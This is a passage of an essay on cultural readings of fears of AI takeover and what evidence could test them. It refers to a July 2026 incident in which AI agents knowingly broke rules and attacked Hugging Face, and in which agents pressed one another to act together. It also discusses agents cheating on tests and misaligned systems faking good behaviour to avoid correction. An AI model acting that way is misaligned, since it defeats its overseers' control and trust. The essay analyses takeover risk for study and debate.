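Cotra nevertheless wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 471*). She means a takeover that begins with the agents seizing control of the AI company itself. Her alarm deserves some weight because she helped investigate the incident on OpenAI's premises, but nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The remaining distance includes the step Thorstad disputes, from wanting some power for a task to seeking enough to disempower humanity.

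If Anna had doubted that capable agents would knowingly break rules to achieve a goal, the attack should make her almost certain that they can. In her calculation, the probability of takeover should rise much less, because agents might cheat on tests for decades without people ever losing control.

### Where the readings do bear

The readings don't count against Russell's reasoning, but much of the case for AI risk rests on other kinds of argument. Some of it relies on historical examples, and a critic can reasonably ask why people chose them. Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to show that a small force can overthrow a large one, and a few cases are enough to show that. Other people use conquest to suggest that the stronger party normally takes over, and they also need to count the cases where it didn't.

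In the early fifteenth century, the Chinese admiral Zheng He visited ports around the Indian Ocean with fleets far larger than any Portugal later sent there. His men fought in Sumatra and Ceylon, but they mostly traded and collected tribute, and China founded no overseas empire. A forecaster who thinks immediately of Cortés and never of Zheng He has probably learned mostly European history. Ali and Cave would be right to call that a bias, and it would make conquest seem more inevitable than it is.

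Probability estimates are vulnerable for a similar reason. Bareis and colleagues found them throughout the papers they reviewed, including one author's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI within a few years. They argue that such figures make speculation seem precise. Forecasters have no record of past takeovers to calibrate against, so they rely partly on what feels plausible, which stories can affect. After the Hugging Face attack, a commenter on Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, wrote that *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film about a computer that takes over the world, "looks more and more like a documentary". The commenter said the remark was not entirely a joke.

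Films can also lower people's estimates of the risk. People in policy who dismiss loss of control as science fiction are, like the commenter, judging it by its resemblance to films. A critic who wants forecasters to discount their fears because of *The Terminator* should also ask sceptics to be less confident.

Bareis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is fair for a takeover in 2100, but people can test some of the premises now. The review's literature search dates from September 2024, nearly two years before the agents at OpenAI provided such a test.

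The readings are probably most useful to people who decide which scenarios to study. O'Sullivan argues that money from effective altruists has shaped what researchers work on, though he concedes that the abstract reasoning he dislikes has clarified questions of control. Someone who pictures the danger as a lone genius who secretly hates humanity will look for hatred and secrecy. In July the danger came from many agents that showed no hatred and made little effort to hide from people.

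Uprising stories also draw attention away from the people who own the machines. In the exchange with LeCun and Russell, Bengio worried that someone greedy for power might unleash a dangerous AI, which he noted wouldn't require superintelligence. Bareis and colleagues report that almost none of their 81 papers discusses the chips, money and politics that any such system would depend on. If a field has neglected some scenarios, that doesn't make the ones it has studied less likely, but it is a good reason for the field to spend some of its research money differently.

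Finally, the slave-revolt reading bears on what people may ethically do about the risk. An obvious remedy for misalignment is to keep AI systems obedient forever. If a system has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake, this remedy looks a lot like slavery, and Dihal's point that a revolt might be justified becomes a practical one. Moral status would not make the system less dangerous, since a being can have a good claim to freedom and still be likely to kill people if it becomes free.

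How developers secure the obedience matters a great deal. Asimov's lost robot has wishes that the First Law suppresses, which is easy to condemn. Bryson's robots would have no wishes that service could frustrate. Some people would find it worse to make a mind that can't even want to object, but at least nobody would suffer.

It is also very hard to tell whether a system has moral status. During the July attack, other agents pressed one to risk its run for the common good. It did what it called an "emotional check", noted that its gut was against the idea, and apparently agreed anyway out of fairness. The agent learned to write from people, who might write the same thing, so its words are weak evidence that it felt anything. A misaligned system would also have reason to plead for its freedom whether or not it suffered.

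A temporary arrangement seems easier to defend than a permanent one. Developers would keep control until they could verify a system's goals, and would meanwhile avoid building systems that are likely to have moral status. The history of slavery is a reason to distrust even this arrangement. Canning also promised freedom at a pace that was safe for the owners, and the owners had an incentive to conclude that it was too soon. Someone other than the companies that profit from the systems would have to decide when the control should end.

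### What would count against each reading

A reading doesn't explain the findings if it would fit any possible finding. But each of these readings implies something that could turn out to be false, provided critics commit to it before looking at the evidence.

| Reading | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Uprising stories express a fear of slave revolt | In stories that nobody selected for their fit, machines without owners turn on people as often as servants do, and audiences find them just as frightening |
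| Fear of takeover expresses the loss of white or colonial dominance | Among people who know equally much about AI, the fear is unrelated to racial anxiety or to a belief that the intelligent should rule |
| Fear of takeover expresses the loss of male dominance | Women and men in similar jobs are equally afraid, and threatening men's status doesn't change what they expect of machines |
| Believers project their own wish to dominate | People who dislike hierarchy expect a takeover as often as people who favour it |
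| Audiences picture intelligent machines as white because they rank white people highest | Machines are white no more often than the human characters in the same works |

The evidence on whiteness leans slightly against the reading, because the writers in Beguš's study made their artificial humans white about as often as their human characters. Researchers have hardly begun to collect evidence on the other readings.

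The attack on Hugging Face offers another way to test the claim that people would believe in a takeover whatever the facts were. If a survey asked the same people about AI takeover before and after July 2026, researchers could compare how much people with and without racial or gender anxieties changed their minds. If worry rose by the same amount in both groups, that would suggest that both were responding to the news. If it rose only among the anxious, the critics would have a much better case.

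If developers showed that their agents reliably stop and report when a task is impossible, people who became no less worried would be showing the insensitivity to evidence that a debunking argument depends on. So would sceptics who learned about the July attack and didn't become any more worried.

The misalignment argument should face the same demand. It would look weaker if agents became more trustworthy as they became more capable, without any special effort from their developers, and if they stayed honest when they could cheat without being caught. But a misaligned system might behave well to avoid correction, so a defender of the argument can interpret good behaviour as a disguise. Defenders should therefore say in advance which observations would reassure them, such as good behaviour by agents that don't know anyone is testing them.
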